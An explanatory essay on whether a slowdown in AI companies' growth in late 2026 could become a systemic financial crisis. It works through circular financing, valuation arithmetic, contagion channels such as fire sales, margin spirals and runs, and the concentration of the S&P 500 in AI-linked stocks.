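# Could a slowdown at AI companies set off a financial crisis?

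## AI companies, unrealised valuations and what counts as a systemic crisis

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, investors have put money into artificial intelligence because they believe the companies selling it will grow very fast for many years. By late 2026 that belief supported the share prices of some of the world's largest companies, the valuations of younger firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a growing amount of debt. A slowdown here means that AI companies' revenue or profits grow more slowly than shareholders and lenders had counted on, even if they are still growing.

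Central banks have begun to consider that possibility. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says that AI valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that banks with few AI assets could still be hurt through their links with other lenders. Prices were already falling by then. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, shares of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 47.5%, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). On 4 December the index fell another 1.47%, to 7,297.

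Losses like these hurt shareholders. Whether they could also bring down lenders, freeze markets and harm people who never owned technology shares depends first on how the companies are connected.

### The companies and the money that passes between them

Chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the processors that run AI models, and firms such as Dell and Super Micro build those processors into servers. Hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), buy the servers in bulk, partly for their own products and partly to rent out. Specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent out computing power mainly for AI. Data-centre developers find land, arrange electricity and put up buildings that they lease to the other companies. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the models and sell access to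 them. Some companies fit several categories. Alphabet, for example, is a hyperscaler that also designs chips and builds its own models. Shares in any of these companies are AI-linked stocks if their price depends heavily on AI spending or AI revenue.

Money enters this chain when, say, a bank pays an AI lab for a coding assistant. The lab passes much of that money, and a good deal more raised from investors, to a hyperscaler or specialist cloud firm in return for computing time. The cloud firm spends it on chips and rent, and the building's developer uses the rent to repay its loan. Chipmakers and hyperscalers also send money the other way by buying stakes in the labs and cloud firms that are their customers, and they back some of those customers' borrowing. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the US Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, chip designers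 often guarantee a minimum resale value for the chips that smaller firms pledge as security for loans. Deals in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier are called circular financing. There are also leases and purchase contracts for years ahead, which are part of some $3 trillion in commitments that big technology companies do not record as debt, according to a Federal Reserve count reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

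Circular financing ties companies in the chain more closely together and makes their sales harder to interpret. If a chipmaker's investment pays for part of a customer's order, the chipmaker's sales no longer show how much the customer would buy out of its own earnings. If that customer gets into trouble, the chipmaker's revenue forecast and the value of its stake both fall, as Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) explain in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

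Something similar happened on 4 December, when shares in several AI-related companies fell. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave dropped sharply. Nebius, Dell and Super Micro did too, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). OpenAI's revenue does not explain all of these falls, though. Nvidia lost 7.81% after a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late, and the US government announced the same day that the economy had lost jobs in November.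 We cannot tell from a single day's trading which of these mattered most.

### Why slower growth can cut a share price by a quarter

A share gives its owner a claim on a company's future profits. Investors count distant profits for less than near ones, because they could earn interest in the meantime and because distant profits may never arrive. The yearly return they demand for holding the share is the discount rate, r. If next year's profit is E, and profit then grows at a steady rate g for ever, the share is worth the sum of all those profits, each discounted back to today:

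P = E/(1 + r) + E(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + E(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

As long as r is larger than g, the terms shrink and the sum comes to E/(r − g). The price divided by next year's profit, which investors call the multiple, is therefore

P/E = 1/(r − g).

Suppose that investors demand 8% a year and expect profits to grow by 5% a year. The multiple is 1/0.03, or about 33. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, the multiple falls to 1/0.04, or 25, and the share loses a quarter of its value. The company has not made a loss or missed a payment, and its profits still rise every year.

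A one-point fall in expected growth reduces a valuation by a larger percentage when the price already assumed faster growth. If g falls from 3% to 2%, the multiple drops by 17%, from 20 to about 17, but if g falls from 6% to 5%, it drops by a third, from 50 to 33.

Valuing a young AI company requires two stages of growth, because investors don't expect growth of 40% a year to last for ever. If a firm's profit grows by 40% a year for five years and by 4% a year after that, with r still at 8%, its shares are worth about 100 times next year's profit. Profits more than six years away account for about 88 of that 100. If growth in the first five years is 30% instead, the multiple is about 70, so shareholders lose 30% even though profits nearly quadruple over the period.

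In October 2026, for example, Alphabet's market value fell by half a trillion dollars in a day after its results showed search advertising, its main source of revenue, growing more slowly than predicted (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*).

This crude formula assumes that all profit reaches the shareholders, and it depends on two numbers that nobody can observe, the discount rate and the growth rate. A multiple of 25 fits a discount rate of 8% with growth of 4%, but it fits 9% with 5% equally well. So one cannot tell from a high price alone whether investors are too hopeful about growth or simply content with a low return. But the formula does show that large losses can happen without a disaster at the company.

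### What could start a slowdown

Anything that lowers expected profits or raises the discount rate will reduce these valuations. Weak revenue is the most obvious trigger, and OpenAI's flat autumn is a small example. Cheaper rival models could have the same effect even while the use of AI keeps growing. Landymore describes corporate customers who were alarmed by their bills and have capped their spending or begun to mix in cheaper Chinese models.

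Higher interest rates raise r. In the formula, a one-point rise in r lowers a company's valuation exactly as much as a one-point fall in g, and it affects every company at once. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, the usual starting point for a discount rate, was 5.02% on 4 December. Futures prices then implied a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

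A shortage of finance is a different kind of trigger because it can stop growth that customers would have paid for. Many labs and specialist cloud firms spend more than they take in, so they need new money every year and must build less if lenders or shareholders hold back. Bomey lists tightening credit as one cause of the November sell-off.

Governments could also slow the industry, intentionally or not. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on new data centres, and stricter export controls could reduce Nvidia's and AMD's sales. The labs or their governments might also agree to develop stronger models more slowly. Such an agreement would probably hurt chipmakers and data-centre developers most, because the labs would save some of the cost of training.

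The triggers affect one another. For example, weak revenue makes lenders cautious, and a lab that cannot borrow may fall behind its rivals and earn even less.

### Gains on paper and gains in cash

When a company's share price falls, its shareholders' holdings lose value, but the company keeps the money it raised by selling the shares. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 is an example. The company sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum ever in a first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, so someone who had paid $8,300 for 100 shares at the offer price then held shares worth $11,510. The $3,210 gain was unrealised, and would be realised, or turned into cash, only if the owner sold. By the close of the next day,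 the price had fallen to $88.91 and the unrealised gain to $591. An owner who sold at the peak kept the $3,210, while whoever bought those shares had an unrealised loss of $2,619.

The value of a whole company is nearly always unrealised in this sense. Market value is the latest price multiplied by all the shares, though only a few of them have sold at that price. At $83 a share, Anthropic's $81.3 billion corresponds to about 980 million shares, perhaps 5% to 7% of the company. Estimates of the total also differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion, using the first day's closing price of $97. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) put it at more than $2 trillion, using the opening price of $111.50. The difference in price explains only part of that gap. The first figure implies about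 13 billion shares and the second about 18 billion, presumably because one count leaves out employees' options and other shares not yet issued.

An unrealised valuation is a gain or a company value that exists on paper because nobody has yet sold at that price. Nvidia's market value fell by more than $2.5 trillion between 6 October and 20 November, but nobody paid out $2.5 trillion, and for long-standing shareholders the fall mostly cancelled gains they had never turned into cash. The loss becomes dangerous to others when somebody has borrowed against the paper value or has been spending as though it were cash.

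### A correction, a recession or a systemic crisis

A stock market correction is conventionally a fall of more than 10% from a recent high. The S&P 500 crossed that threshold on 20 November 2026, joining the Nasdaq, an index heavy with technology shares. The threshold measures only prices, and a sharp fall in asset prices may or may not damage the rest of the financial system. To conclude that a fall had stayed a mere correction, an observer would want to see sound companies still able to sell bonds at interest rates not much above the government's, banks and funds meeting withdrawals without trouble, and jobs and household spending keeping to roughly their earlier path.

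In the second outcome, a correction comes with a recession, and lenders lose money, perhaps a great deal of it, but carry on lending. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body whose dating of American recessions most economists accept, defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Employment, incomes and output would all have to fall. The figures for November 2026 are far from meeting that definition. American employers cut 6,000 jobs after adding 144,000 in October, but that is only one month, and the unemployment rate fell to 4%, mainly because people had left the workforce. Even a recession would not show that AI was responsible, since rising interest rates and expensive energy could cause one on their own. The evidence for AI's role would be cancelled orders for chips and data centres,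 or a drop in spending concentrated among households that own shares.

A systemic crisis is a breakdown in lending, payments or market trading severe enough to harm the wider economy. Its signs are that companies with good prospects cannot borrow at any reasonable rate, banks refuse to lend to one another overnight, investment funds stop paying out to investors who want to leave, and sellers cannot find buyers even for safe bonds. The failure of one firm, even a large one, does not qualify. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists the soundness of individual institutions and the stability of the whole system as separate tasks for the central bank. If a specialist cloud firm went bankrupt and its lenders absorbed the loss, individual institutions would suffer but the system would remain stable.

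A systemic crisis requires widespread contagion, which is the spread of losses or panic from one firm, market or country to others. Contagion among AI-linked stocks, of the kind that may have run from OpenAI to Oracle on 4 December, is common and can stop there. The telling sign of a systemic crisis is trouble at institutions with little stake in AI. Analysts at the rating agency Moody's drew up a scenario in which AI valuations drop by 40% and the damage spreads through "contagion channels" to banks, pension funds and consumers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *AI contagion channels show huge economic risk if bubble bursts* (2026). The global financial crisis of 2008 is the standard example of such contagion. It began in credit outside the banking system, among firms that issued, packaged and insured American mortgages, and few people could see how those firms depended on the banks and on one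 another. Nearly 500 banks collapsed between 2008 and 2013, according to the consultancy Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, and the recession was the worst in 80 years.

Rescues make these outcomes harder to tell apart. In the spring of 2023 three large American banks failed within two months, the authorities protected depositors and offered emergency loans to other banks, and no recession followed. By the definition above that was not a systemic crisis, but nobody knows what would have happened if the authorities had not intervened. Large-scale emergency lending is therefore evidence of a systemic threat, even when no recession follows. Such lending may also be harder to count on than it was. Vamvakidis and Wu argue that high government debt, renewed inflation and higher borrowing costs leave policymakers much less room to support the economy after a shock than they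 had in the past.

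## Theory: how a fall in share prices can become a financial crisis

A fall in share prices harms people who own no shares only if it changes what somebody does, such as when a fund sells in a hurry, a borrower stops paying, or a household puts off buying a car. Economists have described six main ways this can happen. Each requires particular conditions. One often sets off another, so a serious crisis usually involves several.

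### Shared holdings

Two funds that have never done business together can still hurt each other if they own the same shares. If one sells a large amount quickly, the price drops and the other has to value its own holding at the lower price. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025) calls this indirect contagion, as opposed to direct contagion, which spreads between institutions linked by a contract such as a loan.

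The lower price does little further harm unless it makes the second fund sell as well. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) models how such selling might spread. In the model, each bank (meaning any institution that invests with borrowed money) holds a few assets from a common pool. A bank fails when its losses exceed its own capital. It then sells everything, which lowers the price of each asset it held. The paper makes one bank fail, or one asset lose value, and counts the failures that follow. As in an epidemic, the chain dies out if each failure causes, on average, fewer than one more. If the average is above one, the chain can bring down a large part of the system.

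The outcome depends heavily on leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold assets, measured as assets divided by the owner's own capital. An investor with no debt has leverage of one and cannot fail in this model, because it cannot lose more than it has. Below a critical level of leverage, the whole system is stable. Intermediate levels of diversification are the most dangerous, because banks have enough assets in common to pass on losses but too little variety to survive them. When each bank owns very few assets, their holdings barely overlap and losses don't spread, and when each owns a great many, no bank suffers much from a fall in one or two. For some combinations of leverage and diversification, chain reactions are rare but bring down nearly every bank when they occur, so years without trouble would not prove that such a system was safe.

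Real funds often have to sell well before they go bankrupt, as some solvent funds that traded shares by statistical rules did in 2007. The model leaves out such sales, so it probably understates the danger.

AI-linked stocks clearly meet the condition of overlap. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, points out that when a few companies make up much of the market, a fall in their value reaches passive funds and retirement accounts. But an index fund does not have to sell Nvidia when the price drops unless its savers withdraw money. Shared holdings therefore spread the loss widely, but by themselves they force few investors to sell.

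### Leverage, margin calls and fire sales

Suppose a fund holds assets of 100, bought with 10 of its own capital and 90 of borrowed money. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 10. If the assets lose 2% of their value, the fund has assets of 98 and still owes 90, so its capital falls to 8 and its leverage rises to 12.25. If its managers or lenders insist on leverage of 10, the fund can hold assets of only 80, so it must sell 18 and use the money to repay debt.

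A loss of 2 has led to a sale of 18. In general, a fund that returns to leverage of L sells L − 1 times what it lost. With leverage of 2, the same 2% fall would lead to a sale of only 2, and a fund without debt would not have to sell.

Now suppose many funds are in the same position, and their selling pushes the price down another 2.5%. The fund loses 2 on its remaining 80, its capital falls to 6, and it must sell another 18. Prices have fallen less than 5% in total, but the fund has shrunk from 100 to 60. This is a fire sale, a forced sale that pushes prices down and causes losses for others who hold the same asset. It can continue even if there is no further change in the profits of the companies whose shares the funds are selling.

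The spiral happens only when buyers are scarce. If an investor with plenty of cash bought the first 18 at close to the old price, the spiral would stop there. In the model in *Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015), one bank's sales hurt other banks only because there are few potential buyers. Such buyers may be especially hard to find after a boom. According to *Leverage, Moral Hazard and Liquidity* (Acharya and Viswanathan), institutions borrow heavily in good times, so when a shock comes they can borrow little more to buy assets at low prices.

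The example also assumes that funds keep their leverage fixed. A family whose house loses value usually keeps it and lets its leverage rise. Adrian and Shin (2008), who use similar arithmetic in *Liquidity and Leverage*, found this pattern among households in American data from 1963 to 2006. They also found that commercial banks kept their leverage roughly constant, while securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, raised theirs in good times and cut it in bad ones. If the fund in the example lowered its target from 10 to 8 after the first loss, it would have to sell 34 rather than 18.

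Lenders can cause the same result by changing their terms. The margin, or haircut, is the part of an asset's price that a lender will not finance, and a margin call is a demand that the trader put up more money. When share prices crashed in October 1987, the margin on a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) rose from $5,000 to $15,000, according to Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). A trader with $15,000 could then hold only one contract instead of three, even without having lost any money.

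Brunnermeier and Pedersen combine this margin spiral with the loss spiral of the worked example. They distinguish market liquidity, the ease with which people can trade an asset, from funding liquidity, the ease with which traders can borrow. When traders run short of funding, they buy less, so prices swing more. Lenders respond to the larger swings by raising margins, and traders have to buy even less. Together, the two spirals do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

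None of this happens while traders have plenty of spare capital. When they are near their limit, however, a small additional loss can abruptly turn easy trading into hardly any. The margin spiral also depends on whether lenders know why a price has fallen. If they are sure that buyers are only briefly absent, they can safely lower the margin, because the price is likely to recover, but they raise it if they can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news. These causes seem hard to tell apart for shares in young AI companies, because the value of those shares depends on growth many years away that no lender can check.

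A trader who is short of capital cuts back on everything, particularly assets with high margins, so losses on chipmakers' shares could disrupt trading in securities that have no connection with AI. Something like this happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Contagious Margin Calls* (Foley, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found that margins rose by more than 300% and that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew from stock markets around the world.

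### Defaults along a chain of lenders and customers

If an AI lab stops paying a specialist cloud firm, the cloud firm may miss its own payments to the bank that financed its chips and the developer that owns its building. The missed payments stop spreading at any creditor that can cover its loss out of its own capital.

*Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) works out when a chain would continue. It describes four groups of banks arranged in a ring, where A keeps deposits with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. This is useful in normal times because the groups' customers want cash at different times. Then A's customers unexpectedly ask for more cash than the whole system has ready. Every group could raise more by selling long-term investments early, at a loss, but each would rather withdraw its deposits from its neighbour. These withdrawals cancel out, so A gets no extra cash.

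Each group has a buffer, the amount it can raise by selling investments early without causing its remaining depositors to withdraw. A fails if the extra demand for cash exceeds its buffer. D then loses z(c − q), where z is the amount D placed with A, c is what A promised for each unit and q is what A can pay. D fails if this loss exceeds its own buffer. If D fails, its forced sales add to the loss it passes to C, and both C and B fail too.

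The same shock does less damage if every group spreads its deposits over all the others. Each group then has only half as much deposited with A as D had in the ring, and its buffer may be large enough to absorb the loss. Damage is also limited if the groups form two separate pairs, because A can then at worst bring down B. More connections can therefore make a system either safer or more dangerous, depending on which groups they link.

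Low sale prices reduce what a failed firm can repay and shrink everyone else's buffer against losses. An asset with few other uses, such as a half-finished data centre in a remote place, would probably sell for a low price during an AI slowdown.

Caccioli reports that researchers who fit models of default chains to real networks of loans between banks typically find little contagion. But most of those networks cover banks in a single country, whereas many of the debts behind AI are outside the banking system. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes these debts. Separate companies borrow from insurers and from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses, while banks provide the borrowing companies with further funding lines. Losses could travel along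 this chain if one of these companies could not renew its loans, or if its lenders called on a guarantee. The engineering and construction firms at the far end of the chain have "comparatively weak" balance sheets, according to Fortune's (2026) report on another BIS warning.

### Funds that promise cash faster than they can sell

Suppose 100 investors each have a claim of 1 on a fund. The fund has 10 in cash and 90 in loans to companies. The loans will pay in full in three years, but a buyer today would pay only 70% of their value. If ten investors ask for their money, the fund pays them from its cash and nobody is worse off. If 40 ask, it must raise another 30 by selling loans worth nearly 43. The 60 investors who stayed then own loans worth about 47 between them, or 0.79 each. They have lost about a fifth of their money even though every borrower is still paying on time.

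Investors who can foresee this have a reason to leave early, even if they think the loans are sound. The fund can then collapse merely because investors expect it to. This can happen only if the fund has promised to repay investors at short notice and at full value, its assets are slow or costly to sell, and investors ask for more cash than it has. Companies whose shares trade on an exchange don't face this kind of run, because a shareholder who wants to leave must sell to another investor and the company pays nothing.

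A fund can protect itself by limiting withdrawals. Allen and Gale accept that a right to suspend payments would stop ordinary depositors from running on a bank. That right would not help in their ring of banks, because the other banks would use it to refuse bank A its cash. Limits on withdrawals from a fund might cause a milder version of this problem, since an investor who was counting on the money would have to sell something else.

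According to Fortune, Zhang Tao, the BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, said in 2026 that an AI correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the financing comes from hedge funds and private credit. Theory supports this only in part. A hedge fund that borrows overnight can run out of money in a day, but a private credit fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years can wait out a downturn. Its losses may be just as large, but they will emerge slowly.

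### Debt that nobody examines until somebody doubts it

Before the American Civil War, hundreds of banks issued their own paper money. A shopkeeper might look up a note in a specialist newspaper and hold it up to the light before deciding what it was worth. Modern short-term debt, such as a bank deposit or an overnight loan against bonds, exists partly so that people can accept it at face value without checking what backs it.

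*The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom, 2019) explains when it is sensible to lend without investigating the borrower. Suppose a loan of size L has a probability q that the borrower repays nothing. A lender who could find out in advance whether the borrower would fail would save qL on average. If an investigation costs more than qL, nobody investigates, and everybody knows that nobody has. For example, if the loan is $100 million and the chance of failure is 0.1%, finding out would save a lender only $100,000 on average, so lenders would not pay $500,000 for an investigation.

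Now bad news raises the chance of failure to 1%. Knowing the truth is worth $1 million, so some lenders will investigate. The others have to worry that whoever offers them the debt knows something they don't. A smaller loan would remove that worry, but a higher interest rate would not. At $50 million, the information is again worth no more than it costs, so lending falls by half. Lenders can also ask for more collateral or lend for shorter periods. If none of that is enough, they stop lending altogether, as they did against some kinds of collateral in the 2008 crisis.

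Lenders in this example behave exactly as before while the chance of failure stays below 0.5%, then change their behavior suddenly once it passes that level. The debt doesn't have to be very bad for this to happen, because sound borrowers also lose their funding if lenders can't quickly tell them from unsound ones. In the original model, from *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020), the best collateral for debt that people want to trade is other debt, because its value changes least. This works well until bad news about the collateral becomes public, when lenders are left relying on layers of debt that none of them has examined.

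In the stock market, analysts examine companies constantly and prices move every second. When there is bad news about a chipmaker, its share price falls and people keep trading. Dang and colleagues call the features of money markets, where institutions borrow for days or weeks, "polar opposites" of those of stock markets. When lenders in money markets lose confidence, they have no ready price to rely on, so they lend less. Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Debt in the Financial System*, concludes that "all financial panics involve debt".

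This channel would work only if AI losses reached short-term lenders who did not think they were exposed to AI. Poor disclosure makes that more likely. The BIS complained about circular financing and poorly disclosed risk in its annual report for 2026, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026).

### Lower spending and investment

The last channel is household spending, which can fall even without forced sales or unpaid debts. Economists call this the wealth effect: people who lose money on shares tend to spend less, usually by a small fraction of their losses. It matters for the whole economy only if the losses are very large or fall on people who do much of the spending.

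Companies also cut back. A lab worth $500 billion can raise $10 billion by selling new shares equal to about 2% of itself. At half that valuation, it would have to sell about 4% to raise the same amount, and the owners may decide to build less. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes how such a decision would affect other firms, since hyperscalers' spending supports the revenue of builders, landlords, and makers of memory chips, networking gear and power equipment. It also predicts that lower valuations of private AI companies would do limited direct harm to the financial system but could do meaningful harm to hiring, supplier contracts and demand from start-ups.

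Economic growth can slow even if investment in AI doesn't fall. If spending on AI rises from 1% to 2% of national income in one year, it adds roughly a percentage point to that year's growth, leaving aside imported equipment. If it stays at 2% the following year, it adds almost nothing to growth.

A slowdown of this kind is a recession, at least at first. It can become a financial crisis when people who have lost their jobs stop repaying mortgages and car loans, and even banks with no AI borrowers begin to lose money. A central bank would normally cut interest rates long before then, if it had room to.

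### Telling contagion from ordinary interdependence

When AI-linked stocks fall and other markets fall with them, commentators often call it contagion. *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) uses the word only when the link between two markets becomes significantly stronger after a shock. Markets that have always moved together, because their countries trade with each other, for instance, are interdependent.

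A rise in the correlation between the two markets doesn't show that the link between them has strengthened, because correlation rises in turbulent periods even if the link stays the same. Suppose that whenever market X moves by 1%, market Y moves by half a percent in the same direction, plus some random movement of its own. If X's typical daily movement is about as large as Y's random movement, the correlation is 0.45. If X then becomes three times as volatile and nothing else changes, the correlation rises to 0.83, because X's movements now account for more of Y's movement.

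Forbes and Rigobon derived a correction. If p is the measured correlation in the turbulent period, and d is the proportional increase in the variance of X (the square of its typical movement), the underlying correlation is

p / √(1 + d(1 − p²)).

In the example the variance has gone from 1 to 9, so d is 8, and the formula turns 0.83 back into 0.45.

The 1999 working paper applied the correction to the Hong Kong stock market crash of October 1997. Without the correction, Hong Kong's correlation with 15 of 27 other markets rose significantly. Its correlation with Belgium, for example, rose from 0.14 to 0.71. With the correction, only the increase with Italy remained significant. The results for the 1987 crash and the 1994 Mexican crisis were similar.

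"No contagion" is probably too strong a conclusion. The turbulent period lasted only a month, so the corrected figures are very imprecise. Belgium's corrected correlation still more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.37, but the rise was not statistically significant because the margin of error was so wide. The correction also assumes that the shock starts in one market and that nothing else moves both markets at once. *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, a later review by Rigobon, treats feedback between markets and overlooked common causes as remaining sources of bias in such tests. Both are likely in an AI sell-off, especially one that coincides with rising interest rates.

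If foreign or unrelated shares fall along with Nvidia's in a week of volatile trading, the raw correlation alone doesn't show that forced selling or panic has created a new link between them. Margin calls, suspended withdrawals or lenders refusing to renew loans would be better evidence. Links that existed before the fall can still do harm, for example when a Korean chip supplier loses its orders.

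### Why a stock market bubble should be less dangerous than a credit bubble

The theory predicts that the financial system will absorb losses on assets bought without borrowing, but will have much more trouble with losses on assets bought with short-term debt. The table compares owners who each hold shares worth 100 but borrowed different amounts to buy them.

| Leverage | Owner's own capital | Sale needed after a 2% fall to restore leverage | Lenders' loss after a 30% fall |
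|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 20 |

Suppose shares worth 100 fall to 70. An owner with no debt bears the whole loss, which affects others only if that owner spends less. An owner with leverage of 10 has put in 10 and borrowed 90, so the lenders lose 20, and they may have borrowed the money themselves. It also matters how soon the loans fall due. Someone who has lent for ten years has to wait, while someone who lends overnight can refuse to renew the loan the next day and has good reason to do so before other lenders do.

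Brunnermeier and Pedersen give the example of American subprime mortgages. Losses on these mortgages in 2007 and 2008 came to several hundred billion dollars, only about 5% of the value of the stock market, but they fell mainly on institutions that had borrowed heavily and for short periods. Stock market losses eventually exceeded $8 trillion. Nvidia's shareholders lost several times as much as the subprime losses in six weeks of autumn 2026, but on this theory their loss should be less dangerous. Historical research on credit booms supports the same conclusion.

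*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* applies the argument to AI. It argues that a bubble confined to one group of companies differs from a broad credit bubble, and that an AI bust would not spread mainly through household borrowing.

The usual reply is that losses can hurt the economy even without leverage, by reducing spending and investment. According to The Next Web, the BIS warned that disappointing returns could lead to a sudden pullback in financing and a "protracted investment bust", and that a large fall in share prices could have larger economic effects. Defenders of the theory can accept all of this, since they claim only that banks and markets will keep working, and that a recession is easier to recover from when banks do. Workers could still lose their jobs in such a recession.

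A fall in share prices is more of a problem when the company itself has borrowed, even if its shareholders have not. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), expect AI companies to pay for more of their investment with debt and less out of their earnings. Suppose a specialist cloud firm owes 20 and its shares are worth 80. The debt is a fifth of the firm's total value, and a lender would feel safe. If the shares fall to 20, shareholders who did not borrow can absorb the loss of 60, but the debt is now half of the firm's value. The firm has time to recover if the loan falls due in ten years, but if it must renew the loan next spring, the lender may well refuse.

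## Market data: how far index gains and prices rest on a few AI stocks

The S&P 500 weights each company by the market value of its shares available for public trading, so someone who put $1,000 into a fund tracking the index at the end of 2025 put about $350 into seven companies: Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla. The ten largest companies made up about 40% of the index then, compared with about 27% at the peak of the dot-com boom in March 2000, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Guide to the Markets*. The ten largest in 2000 were also more varied, with General Electric, Exxon Mobil and Walmart among them.

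Not all of the seven giants are clearly linked to AI. Apple spends far less on data centres than the hyperscalers, and Tesla still earns most of its money from cars. Excluding those two cuts the group's share of the market from about 35% to 26%, and adding the chipmaker Broadcom brings it back to about 29%. Estimates of AI's share of the market can therefore differ by several percentage points, depending on which reasonable list of companies is used.

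The weights have also changed since then. Nvidia was worth about $5.3 trillion on 6 October 2026, judging by its losses that autumn, and probably made up 7% or 8% of the index. By 20 November its share had fallen to between 4% and 5%.

### Two ways to measure concentration

The top-ten weight is easy to understand, but it takes no account of how the weight is divided among the ten. Economists often use the sum of squared weights instead:

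H = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

Here w₁ is the first company's share of the index, w₂ the second's, and so on. The "effective number" of stocks is 1/H, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same H. For 500 equal companies, the effective number is 500.

Suppose eight companies split 35% of an index equally and 492 others split the remaining 65% equally. H is then about 0.016, and the effective number is 62. If one of the eight grows to 10% of the index while the other seven shrink equally to a combined 25%, the group still holds 35%, but the effective number drops to about 51.

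If all eight lost 40% of their value and the other stocks didn't move, the index would fall by 14% (0.35 × 40%). If the other 492 companies also fell by 10%, the index would lose another 6.5 percentage points, for a total fall of 20.5%. In an index that gave all 500 companies the same weight, the eight losses alone would lower the index by 0.6%.

In the autumn of 2026, the S&P 500 fell 11.6%. Nvidia, which started at 7% or 8% of the index and fell 47.5%, accounted for roughly 3.3 to 3.8 points of that. The rest of the index must have lost nearly 9%, so the decline extended well beyond Nvidia, although many of the other companies that fell were also linked to AI.

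The effective number overstates how well protected a saver is, because it treats each company as a separate bet. Sixty-two separate bets would protect a saver fairly well. But if the eight large companies always rose and fell together, they would amount to one company with a weight of 35%, and the effective number would be about 8. The true figure lies between 8 and 62, depending on how closely the eight companies' shares move together.

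### Who produced the gains

Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated in September 2025 that AI-related stocks had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns, 80% of its profit growth and 90% of its growth in capital spending since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The equal-weighted version of the index, which holds the same companies in equal amounts, also suggests that gains were concentrated. It returned about 43% including dividends from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, compared with about 86% for the ordinary index.

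By a similar calculation, technology companies account for a little over half of the S&P 500's rise during the dot-com boom. They made up about 12% of the index at the end of 1996, when it stood at 741, and about a third at its peak of 1,527 in March 2000. Their share of the rise is smaller than Cembalest's 75%, but the comparison is loose, because his list includes power companies and equipment makers as well as technology firms, and because some of the technology sector's growth in the 1990s came from companies that joined the index during the boom.

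Neither figure should be too surprising, because stocks picked after the event for having risen most will account for most of the gains. Hendrik Bessembinder found in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) that the best-performing 4% of American companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over government bills since 1926. It is normal for a few companies to supply most of the market's gains, but less normal for them to share a single source of growth, as the recent winners do.

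During the dot-com boom, technology companies made up about a third of the index's value but earned only around a sixth of its profits. In late 2025, the ten largest companies made up about 40% of its value and earned about a third of its profits. Investors were still paying extra for expected growth, but the premium was much smaller.

### Three measures of price

The forward price-earnings ratio is the multiple from the growth formula, calculated with the profit that analysts expect over the next twelve months. The cyclically adjusted ratio, which the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller developed, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. Averaging stops stocks from looking cheap in a boom, when profits are temporarily high, or expensive in a recession, when profits are temporarily low.

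The forward and cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratios can differ widely for the same company. Suppose a firm's profits have grown by 20% a year for a decade, it earned $100 million this year, and analysts expect $120 million next year. If the firm is worth $2.5 billion, its forward ratio is about 21 and its cyclically adjusted ratio, ignoring inflation, is about 50. The forward ratio is right if the growth continues, but the cyclically adjusted ratio is a better guide if profits return to their old level.

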